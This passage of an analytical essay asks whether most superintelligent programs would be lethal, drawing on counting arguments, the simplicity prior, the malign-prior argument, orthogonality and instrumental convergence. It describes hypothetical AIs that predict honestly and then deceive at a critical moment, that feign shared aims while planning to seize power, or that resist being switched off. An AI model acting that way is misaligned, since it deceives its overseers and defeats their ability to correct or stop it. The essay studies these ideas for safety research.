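These theorems remove one reason for trusting a count, the assumption that natural languages of equal power would agree. They are not about intelligence or lethality, so they leave open whether such languages would disagree about lethality in particular.

The claim about superintelligence also concerns a different ratio, the number of lethal programs divided by the number of superintelligent ones. David and colleagues define the density of one set within another in this way, as the limit of the ratio between their numbers of members of size *n*. Superintelligent programs may themselves have density 0 among all programs, as they do on Turing machines with a one-way tape, where nearly every program falls off the end of the tape before it can do anything intelligent. Suppose that, of a trillion programs of some size, a million are superintelligent. Almost no programs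 are lethal whether ten of that million are lethal or all but ten are, so a theorem about almost all programs can't be used to distinguish these cases.

Bendkowski and colleagues do work out one ratio of this kind. Among the combinators that finish in at least one order of evaluation, the share that finish in every order goes to 0. They can prove this because they know that the share of all combinators that finish in at least one order stays above zero.

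Their method also gives a weak result about lethality. If P is a combinator with *s* applications, then for every combinator M, the combinator K P M discards M and behaves like P. About one in 8ˢ⁺² large combinators made from S and K has this form, and that share does not shrink as size grows. If P is superintelligent and lethal, so are all of these combinators, and the same reasoning works for a harmless P. So if at least one lethal and one harmless superintelligent combinator exist, the lethal share of superintelligent combinators can approach neither 0% nor 100%. But this rules out very little, because if P has a million applications, 8ˢ⁺² has more than 900,000 digits, and the lethal share could still be extremely close to 0% or 100%.

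In an optimal language, the share of superintelligent programs that are lethal can be close to 0% or close to 100%. We can take an optimal language, put ten 0s in front of every program, and let all strings that start in any other way run one particular lethal superintelligent program. More than 99.9% of superintelligent programs are then lethal. If those strings run a harmless superintelligent program instead, fewer than 0.1% are. Such a language is as contrived as SpaciousC++, but it still meets the definition of optimal, so excluding it requires a further condition.

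We also couldn't settle the matter by having a computer sort the programs. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. For lethality, we can see why if we hold the situation fixed and ignore how long programs take. Given any program *p*, we can write a new program that first runs *p* and then, if *p* finishes, runs a known lethal program. The new program is lethal exactly when *p* halts, so a perfect test for lethality would also be a perfect test for halting, which Turing proved impossible. A similar argument rules out a perfect test for superintelligence.

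Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or finding the density of programs with a given property. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a program halts, but Hamkins and Miasnikov found the density of halting programs for Turing machines with one-way tapes, because nearly all of those programs share a simple feature that determines whether they halt. A similar proof about lethality would need a feature that nearly all superintelligent programs share and that determines whether they kill us.

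## Does giving more weight to short programs settle the matter?

Counting all programs equally gives different answers in different programming languages, so perhaps some programs should count for more. The simplicity prior gives more weight to short programs. It is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple hypotheses, and it leads to a direct argument that most superintelligent programs are lethal.

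### How the weights work

The prior needs a reference machine *U*, the computer or language in which we measure length. *U* reads a program bit by bit and stops when the program is complete, so no program is the beginning of another. A program *p* with a length of |*p*| bits gets the weight

*w*(*p*) = 2^(−|*p*|)

A 3-bit program has weight 1/8 and a 5-bit program has weight 1/32. If we toss a coin for each bit that *U* reads, *w*(*p*) is the chance that the tosses spell out *p*. At most one program can come up, so the weights add up to at most 1.

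The **Kolmogorov complexity** of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list will output them. The total weight of all programs that output *x* is 2^(−K(*x*)), up to a constant factor.

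This prior is less arbitrary than it may look, because in some languages equal counting produces it. Suppose that *U* ignores any text after a complete program. Of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits, 128 begin with a given 3-bit program and 32 with a given 5-bit program. This 4-to-1 ratio matches the ratio of the two programs' weights, and it holds at every greater length. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) proves that in such languages the share of *n*-bit strings that produce a given output approaches the total weight of the programs that produce it. By the same reasoning, the lethal share of superintelligent programs of length *n* approaches the weight of the lethal ones divided by the weight of all the superintelligent ones.

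Short programs had no effect on density in the earlier counts because each appeared only once. Here, each reappears at every greater length with junk attached. (We have to count whole lengths at a time, to avoid the earlier problem with alphabetical order.)

### The argument for a lethal majority

A general planner could have a slot for a utility function and make plans that score highly on whatever function we put there, though real AI systems may or may not have such a slot. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short formula captures what people care about, and that leaving out one part could ruin the result. For example, a future shaped by every human value except our dislike of boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated forever.

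Suppose the planner takes 10,000 bits, a simple goal such as making as many copies as possible of some molecule takes 20, and a goal that protects humans takes 1,020. Both programs include the planner, so only the 1,000-bit difference between the goals affects the odds. It favours the simple goal by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, a number with 302 digits. Even a 10-bit difference would give odds of 1,024 to 1. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, about as much text as one long sentence, so if human values are nearly as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, the real odds would favour the simple goal far more.

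This calculation compares one simple goal with one protective goal, but whether lethal programs are in the majority depends on the total weight of each kind. Weight falls so quickly with length that the shortest goals matter most, and the argument works only if those are lethal. Some may not be, since a planner that aims only to switch itself off at once might be as short as the one that makes molecules.

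A protective goal might also be shorter than it looks, because a program can point to human values instead of spelling them out. It could give the laws of physics, the starting conditions of the universe, and directions for finding humans in it. The complexity of human values can't be greater than the length of that description, although the directions could be long. A planner that can observe people after it starts might need only a rule for identifying them and learning what they want. The rule would have to define "want" precisely, and nobody knows how many bits that takes.

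### How a change of machine reverses the odds

The length of a program depends on the reference machine, but the **invariance theorem** limits how much. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

K*ᵤ*(*x*) ≤ K*ᵥ*(*x*) + *c*

Here *c* is the length of an emulator, a program that makes *U* behave like *V*. The theorem holds because putting the emulator in front of the shortest program for *x* on *V* gives a program for *x* on *U*. Changing machines can therefore change a weight by a factor of up to about 2^*c*.

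A constant of 1,000 bits changes the complexity of a million-bit string by only 0.1%, but it could cancel the 1,000-bit difference that the argument about goals depends on. Existing programming languages can differ by about this much. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and programmers have competed to write the shortest program for it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes as possible lengths, depending on the language. The gap between the shortest and longest is 720 bits, which changes the program's weight by a factor of 2⁷²⁰.

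We can also choose a machine on which the protective goal is short. Let *V* work like *U* except in the planner's goal slot, where a single 0 stands for the protective goal and a 1 means that a goal written in *U*'s code follows. The protective goal now takes 1 bit and the simple goal takes 21, so the odds are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, in favour of the protective goal. All other goals together get at most half the weight in the slot. *V* can still run everything that *U* can, and no program needs more than one extra bit. But an emulator for *V* on *U* has to contain the protective goal, so it takes about 1,000 bits. The reversal is consistent with the invariance theorem because the theorem's constant is that large.

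If the difference in length on *U* is greater than the combined length of the two emulators, the same goal is shorter on *V*. So if protecting humans took a billion extra bits on *U*, the simple goal would still be shorter on every machine for which both emulators are under a million bits. Yudkowsky's argument therefore gets stronger the more complex human values are, but only for machines whose emulators to and from *U* are short enough.

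Researchers who use Kolmogorov complexity usually avoid this problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine, a practice that *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes and follows. The claim that most superintelligent programs are lethal doesn't hold for every universal machine if at least one harmless superintelligent program exists, because we can build that program into the machine as a one-bit instruction.

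The choice of machine matters less in prediction, the task for which Ray Solomonoff developed this prior in the 1960s. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that if a mixture of predictors gives one of them an initial weight of *w*, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most −log *w*. With a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. Predictions based on different machines also converge as data arrive, although *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this reassurance conflicts with the use of computable approximations, which are needed because no program can compute the prior exactly. Nobody has data about randomly drawn superintelligences with which to correct a count of them that starts from a poor choice of machine.

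### Can we rule out rigged machines?

An obvious objection is that *V* is contrived, since nobody designs a programming language with human survival as a one-bit instruction. It seems reasonable to ignore machines designed to support a particular conclusion, but a rule that excludes them needs a way to tell natural machines from contrived ones.

Müller tried to find one. He starts with a natural machine, U_nice, and a string of a million random bits, which has a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000) on U_nice. He then defines U_bad, which outputs that string if the first bit it reads is 0, and behaves like U_nice on the remaining bits if the first is 1. The string's weight on U_bad is more than 1/2. Müller noticed that U_bad can emulate U_nice after reading one extra bit, whereas U_nice needs the whole million-bit string to emulate U_bad. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally the ones that are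 hard to emulate.

To test this idea, he imagined a random walk among universal machines. After reading a random bit, a machine may act like a different machine, and the next bit may change it again. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, that share could measure how natural the machine is, and we could average program weights over all machines.

Müller shows that the walk never settles by constructing an endless chain of universal machines. The walk moves from the first machine to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.289, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least that chance of following it forever without returning. He also shows that the walk does settle when it is restricted to certain sets of machines,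 but then someone has to choose the set.

That choice brings back the original problem. For any set of machines that works, we can make another by applying the same translation to every machine's outputs, such as swapping the source code of a lethal program with that of a harmless one. The new set works equally well, but the two programs have swapped probabilities. Müller compares this to renaming the things that strings describe, and concludes that there is "no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". Excluding such a swap as contrived wouldn't avoid the problem, because measuring how contrived it is would require a reference machine.

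*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests choosing a natural way of encoding programs, since that is easier to defend than a natural machine. This may help when people already agree on an encoding, but Müller's renaming applies to encodings too. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each emulate the other with a short program. Whichever of *U* and *V* is the standard, this excludes the other. Leike and Hutter also object, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that the requirement only moves the choice to the standard machine.

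Some machines are still better choices than others. Even Müller thinks 2^(−1,000,000) is a better answer than 1/2 for his random string. A survey of existing languages would probably find none with a short instruction for protecting humanity, which gives some support to the claim that protective goals are longer in the languages people use. But that support comes from a judgement about those languages, not from the mathematics of the simplicity prior.

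### Intelligence scores depend on the machine too

The reference machine can also affect which programs count as superintelligent. There are infinitely many possible intellectual tasks, so "nearly every intellectual task" in the definition has the same problem as "most". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that solves this problem with a simplicity prior.

In their framework, an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and acts again. The **Legg-Hutter intelligence** of an agent π is

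Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

where the sum is over all computable environments ν, and V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect in ν, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, chooses its actions to maximise this sum, so it gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same reference machine.

AIXI can score very badly if the scoring uses a different machine from AIXI's own. Leike and Hutter take the first action AIXI would choose and give 99.9% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

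"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also describes a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy, such as doing nothing. This prior gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure. AIXI departs only if it already expects very little reward from continuing. While it follows the policy, it sees what it would see in a normal world, so it never learns that departing would not end its rewards. In prediction, more data eventually correct a bad prior, but here the agent's own choices prevent it from collecting the data it needs.

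If the intelligence measure uses a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, a program that does nothing can score within a thousandth of the maximum. Such programs are harmless, and because they are short, they could make up most of the weight if they counted as superintelligent. Most superintelligent programs would then be harmless for the absurd reason that they do nothing.

Requiring short emulators might not exclude this case. According to Leike and Hutter's estimates, the dogmatic machine needs about 10 extra bits to emulate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to emulate the dogmatic one, the emulator mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and a policy of doing nothing is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter still consider such machines unnatural. A simpler solution is to define superintelligence by a finite list of tasks that people care about, such as proving theorems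 and designing drugs, which needs no prior over environments. This would determine which programs to count, but their weights would still depend on the machine.

### What would the shortest superintelligent programs be?

The simplicity prior gives most of its weight to short programs, so the lethal share may depend on what the shortest superintelligent programs do. One candidate is a brute-force planner like AIXItl. Its code is short, and specifying its limits on length and running time adds little, because even enormous numbers can have short descriptions. AIXItl is uselessly slow, but running time doesn't affect a program's weight.

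AIXItl doesn't fit the earlier picture of a program with a slot for its goal, because it maximises a reward supplied from outside. Its code describes neither human values nor a simpler goal to replace them, so the 1,000-bit difference doesn't apply. Whether it is lethal would depend on who controls the reward and whether AIXItl could seize that control, and we can't infer either from the length of its code.

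Another candidate is a program that simulates a simple universe and lets intelligence evolve there. Xu estimates that this would take roughly 16 bytes in the Game of Life, with 10 to 1,000 as a reasonable range. The rule takes as little as 4 to 6 bytes, a starting pattern perhaps 8, and instructions for reading an output from some cell about 2. Xu calls the 8-byte figure a guess, and nobody has found a pattern of that size that produces intelligent life. A superintelligent program would also need a way to give the simulated beings tasks and some reason for them to answer.

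The range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is 7,920 bits wide, almost eight times the difference that produced odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, so we can't tell whether planners or simulations carry more weight. A planner's goal is written into a slot in its program, but beings that evolve in a simulation could have complicated goals that no part of the program describes, just as human values arose in a universe whose physical laws may be fairly simple. High complexity therefore counts more clearly against a planner's goal than against an evolved one.

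### Agents inside the prior

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such simulated beings could take control of predictions made with the simplicity prior. Xu's version of the argument starts from the idea that a program can do a job indirectly. He imagines a language called python^10, which deletes every letter or digit outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write nearly any program in python^10 is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and run it with the command `exec`. Any safety feature that python^10 had and Python lacked would be useless, because the shortest programs would bypass it.

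The same thing could happen when somebody uses the prior to predict what a person will type next:

1. Many programs reproduce everything the person has typed so far. Some simulate our universe and find the person in it. Others simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.
2. If the simpler universe makes for a shorter program overall, its inhabitants have a large influence on the prediction.
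3. They could work out that this is happening, predict correctly for a long time, and then give a false prediction when an important decision depends on it.

Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly and later cheats need not be longer than one which always predicts honestly, because the inhabitants decide to cheat on their own, which requires no extra code. Xu also argues that the influences of inhabitants of different universes may not cancel out, because a program's weight falls so fast with its length that a single simple universe may dominate.

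*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a blog post by nostalgebraist, raises a more basic difficulty. No program can compute the simplicity prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate people who use it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow, so the beings would have little influence over the predictions they could understand. A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals make officials trust an adviser without building a copy of the government.

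Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of the argument, came to think that it has no obvious logical flaw. But in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says that it works only if the other universe is simple, evolves intelligent life fairly quickly, and has plenty of spare computing power, and if its inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

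Even if Christiano is right, his argument wouldn't show that most superintelligent programs are lethal. It is about the programs that remain after someone has conditioned the prior on a large amount of data, which Xu puts at a megabyte or more for an important decision. It also requires only one sufficiently simple universe with the right inhabitants. The argument does weaken the assumption that we could classify short programs by reading the goals in their code, since a program with only a few rules for switching cells on and off might produce agents whose goals aren't written in the code.

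## Is it better to count goals than programs?

Much of the trouble with counting programs comes from details unrelated to danger, such as comments, leftover text and the choice of language. Goals look easier to count, because a thousand copies of a program that differ only in their comments share one goal and would count once. Anders's step 12 was also about "almost any goals" rather than programs.

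There are infinitely many goals too, however, since an agent could aim to make exactly one paperclip, exactly two, and so on. We can get a finite number by treating a goal as a ranking of a few possible futures, but then the answer depends on how we divide up the future:

- With two futures, "humans survive" and "humans die out", there are 2 rankings, and half of them put extinction first.
- If we split extinction into three futures, according to whether paperclips, sand-counting machines or computers replace us, there are 24 rankings, and 18 of them (75%) put some kind of extinction first.
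- If we split survival into three futures instead, only 6 of the 24 (25%) do.

Even an agreed count of goals wouldn't give the share of lethal programs, because some goals may belong to many more programs than others. Take all superintelligent programs up to some length, so that their number is finite. Let N(*g*) be the number with goal *g*, and let L(*g*) be the share of those that are lethal. Then

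lethal share = Σ N(*g*) × L(*g*) / Σ N(*g*)

where both sums are over all goals. Suppose there are three goals, two of them always lethal and one always harmless. If each lethal goal belongs to 10 programs and the harmless one to 980, then two thirds of the goals are lethal but only 2% of the programs are. To get from goals to programs, we need to know N(*g*), and each program needs to have one definite goal.

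### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known claim about which goals a superintelligence could have is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill can serve any end, so a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making paperclips.

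Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His colleague Stuart Armstrong concedes more, writing in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, because a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

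Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI. We can turn any measurable goal into a reward for AIXI to maximise, so in theory there is an extremely intelligent agent for each one. To extend this to agents that could run on real computers, Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent a goal G and asking it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. It would be intelligent enough to find the most effective design, which is the real-world agent the argument needs. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal, this designer would fail, and so would a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources.

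The thought experiment makes it look implausible that no good design exists, because some obstacle would have to block every route to G. It doesn't prove that one exists, since even a perfect designer can't find a design that isn't there. Armstrong claims less about the AIs that humans could build, saying that his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it. One of them concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent system that answers questions. If we had an Oracle, we could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The weaker AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best served G, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G.

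The same recipe works when G is the protection of humans. If the orthogonality thesis is true, both benign and lethal superintelligent programs are possible. In the formula above, the thesis implies that N(*g*) is greater than zero for almost every feasible goal once the length limit is high enough, but it doesn't determine how large any N(*g*) is. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice. He also believes that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

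### From possible to likely

People often take the thesis to say more than it does. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, distinguishes three claims that its author thinks people run together:

- Almost any goal could in theory go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and goals are almost independent, so learning how intelligent an agent is tells you almost nothing about what it wants.

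The author polled readers about what the thesis implies. In one poll, 14 of 16 said that intelligence and goals are unrelated or only extremely weakly related. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls show little about how common the confusion is, because they had few respondents and the results were so sensitive to wording, but the distinction matters regardless.

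If goals are independent of intelligence, the mix of goals is the same at every level of intelligence. If 1% of all agents had goals that would cause human extinction when pursued by a superintelligence, then 1% of superintelligences would have such goals. So even independence doesn't imply that most superintelligences would cause extinction. To conclude that almost all would, one must also assume that goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all goals, which requires a way to measure proportions of goals.

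*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more cautious inference. It takes the thesis to mean that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. So if agents with most possible goals tend to do something, such as seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying an AI, that it won't do the same. This conclusion is much weaker than a prediction of disaster.

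### Two to the trillionth power

Computer scientists and philosophers have long talked about a space of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software, argues that there are infinitely many, and credits Aaron Sloman with describing the structure of this space in 1984. Bostrom imagines all human minds as a small cluster within it, where the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. This picture is a good reason not to assume that an AI will resemble us. But we can't use it to work out what most minds are like without a way to measure the volume of the space, and a mind could be very unlike ours and still be harmless.

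Yudkowsky makes the space finite by considering only minds that fit into a trillion bits. There are up to about 2^1,000,000,000,000 of them, a number with roughly 301 billion digits. He concludes that we should be wary of saying that all minds do something or that no mind does, because a single exception among so many would make either claim false.

A single harmless superintelligence would disprove the claim that all of them are lethal, and a single lethal one would prove that some are. Both conclusions hold whether only one is lethal or all but one are, so neither point shows what most minds do.

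Making the space bigger doesn't help either. The more whole numbers we check, the more likely we are to find a multiple of 1,000, and any 1,000 consecutive numbers must include one. But the share of multiples stays at about 0.1% however far we go.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

Counting programs by their goals requires a way to tell what each program's goal is, and watching what it does may not be enough. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, want to lose and do so skillfully, or have no preference and move out of habit.

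Armstrong and Mindermann made this problem precise for human behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by a **policy** π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. They then try to split the policy into a **reward function** R, which scores actions in each situation, and a **planner** *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, R) fits the agent if *p*(R) = π.

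For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So even perfect knowledge of how a person would behave in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

We might hope that the simplest pair would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, using Kolmogorov complexity as their measure of simplicity. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. But short instructions can turn π into several pairs that fit and tell us nothing useful:

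- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces π.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes whichever action pays most at once.
- The agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and its planner takes whichever action pays least.

These pairs are close to the minimum complexity. A sensible account of a person is probably much more complex, because it has to include details such as how much irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why they have less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is so, citing the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

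Simplicity also can't distinguish any account from its opposite. If (*p*, R) fits, so does the pair made of −R and a planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions. All of this assumes a reasonable programming language. In a rigged one, the sensible pair could be written as a single 0, just as the protective goal was on the machine *V*.

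Superintelligent programs are a somewhat easier case than people because we can assume that they plan well, which rules out the planner that does the opposite of what would maximize its reward. The second pair in the list is still possible, since a program whose only goal is to do exactly what it does achieves that goal perfectly. So a thousand programs that fill the world with paperclips by different routes could be counted as having one goal or a thousand.

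The lethal share of programs is the same on both readings, because lethality depends on what happens when a program runs, but the share of lethal goals can change a lot. Armstrong and Mindermann think people agree about each other's wishes because they share assumptions about what humans usually want and how they usually go wrong. Nobody has comparable assumptions for arbitrary programs.

### Is there a goal inside the machine?

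We might avoid this problem by finding the goal inside the program itself. That is easy for the planner with a slot for its utility function, and Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of such a design. He also points out that neural networks, evolved algorithms and humans don't seem to work this way.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) names two sides in the dispute over whether AIs have goals of this kind: goal realism and goal reductionism. The paper criticises a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, on AIs that might pretend to share our aims while planning to take power. Goal realists hold that an AI's goal is a real thing that explains its behaviour. Goal reductionists, including Belrose and Pope, hold that the AI has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is our label for a pattern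 in the results.

They give several arguments for reductionism. One is that a system ready for any goal that might appear in its slot has to store knowledge its present goal never uses and pass up shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task also usually works better than assembling it from separate modules, so they expect training to produce few goal slots.

Another argument is that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it in any ordinary sense. In one example, a hospital system uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation, and a second component picks the plan that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals to choose from, the system would pick odd plans that happen to score well, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital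 into cancelling surgery.

Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly every small black dot it sees in its pond is a fly, so it might be aiming at flies or at dots. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which one it was aiming at, and used this to attack the theory of natural selection. They reply that there is no such fact, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

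One reader called the attempt to do away with goals "terrible greedy reductionism" but praised the essay's point that neural networks generalise better than a simple count of possible networks would suggest. Another defended counting goals by contrasting the single entry "The goal is HELPFULNESS" with a dictionary's worth of others, such as "The goal is AARDVARK" and "The goal is ABACUS". A program whose code breaks off after "The goal is" would be shorter than any of these, and would take its goal from whatever random bits came next in memory. This reader concluded that counting and simplicity both favour goals we didn't want. But the example gives the program a slot for the random bits to fill, and Belrose and Pope dispute that AIs have such slots.

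The same reader made a better point about which systems we are counting. Most networks can't carry out long deceptions, but someone who asks about powerful AI has already excluded those networks. The hospital example has a similar weakness. The hospital system does badly on plans unlike the ones it learned from, whereas a superintelligent program has to handle unfamiliar tasks too. This doesn't show that a superintelligent program would have a goal slot, only that another system's failure to pursue anything competently is poor evidence about such a program.

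If superintelligent programs have slots for goals, we can define N(*g*) by checking which goal is in each program's slot. With a simplicity prior, the odds between goals then depend on their lengths, as in the earlier calculation with the planner. If the programs don't have slots, there may be no such thing as the number of programs with a given goal, and we have to count behaviours instead. The reductionist still has to ask how the programs behave in new situations. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots do equally well in the pond, but in a room full of lead pellets only the second would snap at the pellets. Belrose and Pope accept that nobody knows in general which of an AI's habits will determine what it does in unfamiliar circumstances.

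### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

Some philosophers think that the orthogonality thesis holds only for a narrow kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. (Vincent Müller is not the Müller who studied random walks among machines.) The claim that superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the argument's conclusion does not follow from them.

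Müller and Cannon argue that using a single sense of "intelligence" throughout the argument doesn't help. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, as humans do, so it is doubtful that it is compatible with every goal. Instrumental intelligence seems too narrow to be a threat, since a program can play superb chess without any information about the world beyond the board. To make it dangerous, we have to imagine it reasoning beyond the game and noticing that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think this couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning.

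A defender can answer that it could think so and carry on anyway. A planner judges every thought by whether that thought helps achieve the planner's existing goal. Its model of the world could accurately include the fact that killing humans would hurt them, without that fact counting against the plan. Bostrom points out that an agent usually has reason to keep its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Müller and Cannon acknowledge the possibility of moral insight without moral motivation, but think it needs its own argument. They also grant that an instrumental superintelligence could exist, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage.

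The definition of superintelligence can change the lethal share by changing which programs count. Suppose that 1,000 programs outperform us at science, strategy and persuasion, and that 900 of them are lethal. If we also require a superintelligent program to revise its goals after ethical reflection, this might exclude 850 of the lethal programs and none of the others. The lethal share would then fall from 90% to 33%. But the 850 excluded programs would be as dangerous as before, and someone could still run them.

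### Would it discover moral truth?

Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them, can make a stronger objection. It has three steps:

1. There are moral facts, and they forbid killing everyone.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Whoever fully understands a moral fact wants to act on it.

If all this is true, no superintelligence would choose to kill us, and the lethal share would be zero apart from accidents. Defenders of orthogonality often reply with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, which contradicts step 3. Hume's view is contested, and Bostrom doesn't want to rely on it. He suggests that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral ones. Or it might be very good at planning but lack whatever lets us grasp moral facts, which contradicts step 2.

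Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom's point is that this may be irrational, but it wouldn't stop the man from planning brilliantly to get what he wants.

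Armstrong sets aside the dispute over moral realism, which we can't currently settle by experiment. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to fire because people will die, so he asks how intelligent a bomb would have to be before it began to refuse. He adds that designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to stop their AI from becoming moral, and that the realist has to say they would always fail.

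This is a good argument against the claim that superintelligence is *necessarily* moral, but a weaker one against the claim that it usually is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* observes that a strong correlation between intelligence and good motives is consistent with a few exceptions, and Armstrong's arguments establish only those exceptions. Such a correlation could make the lethal share small even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

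Moral realism could also raise the share. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this position, and they say extinction might not harm anyone. If those arguments were correct, step 1 would be false, and steps 2 and 3 would imply that every superintelligence would favour our extinction.

### Values that come partly with intelligence

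Values and intelligence may be linked without one determining the other, a view that Jessica Taylor calls "obliqueness". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues for such a link and dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic. According to the paper, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence that developed this way has values built in from the start.

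The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests other possible links. A system may need some real sense of social responsibility to model social behaviour well, or AI with wholly alien motives may be possible but so hard to make that developers end up copying evolved brains. Both ideas are mainly about which AIs are practical to build, but a program that nobody could find in practice is still a possible program.

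In the formula, a partial link makes N(*g*) larger for some goals than for others, and the effect on the lethal share depends on which goals gain. If learning to understand people tends to produce concern for them, the share falls, though it might not fall far. If protective goals became ten times as common, going from 1% of programs to 10%, 90% would still lack them. But the values that most reliably evolve alongside intelligence are those that keep an organism alive. An AI that acquired a strong wish to survive in the same way would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, so this kind of link could raise the lethal share.

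## Do most goals give a reason to seek power?

A machine could resist being switched off without valuing survival for its own sake. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it can't make any while it is off, so staying on is a means to that goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly all goals lead to the same few aims, and that we should expect an intelligent machine to protect itself, keep its present goals, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom added better technology to the list and called the idea instrumental convergence. Later writers often group these aims together as power, because each makes an agent better able to achieve its goals.

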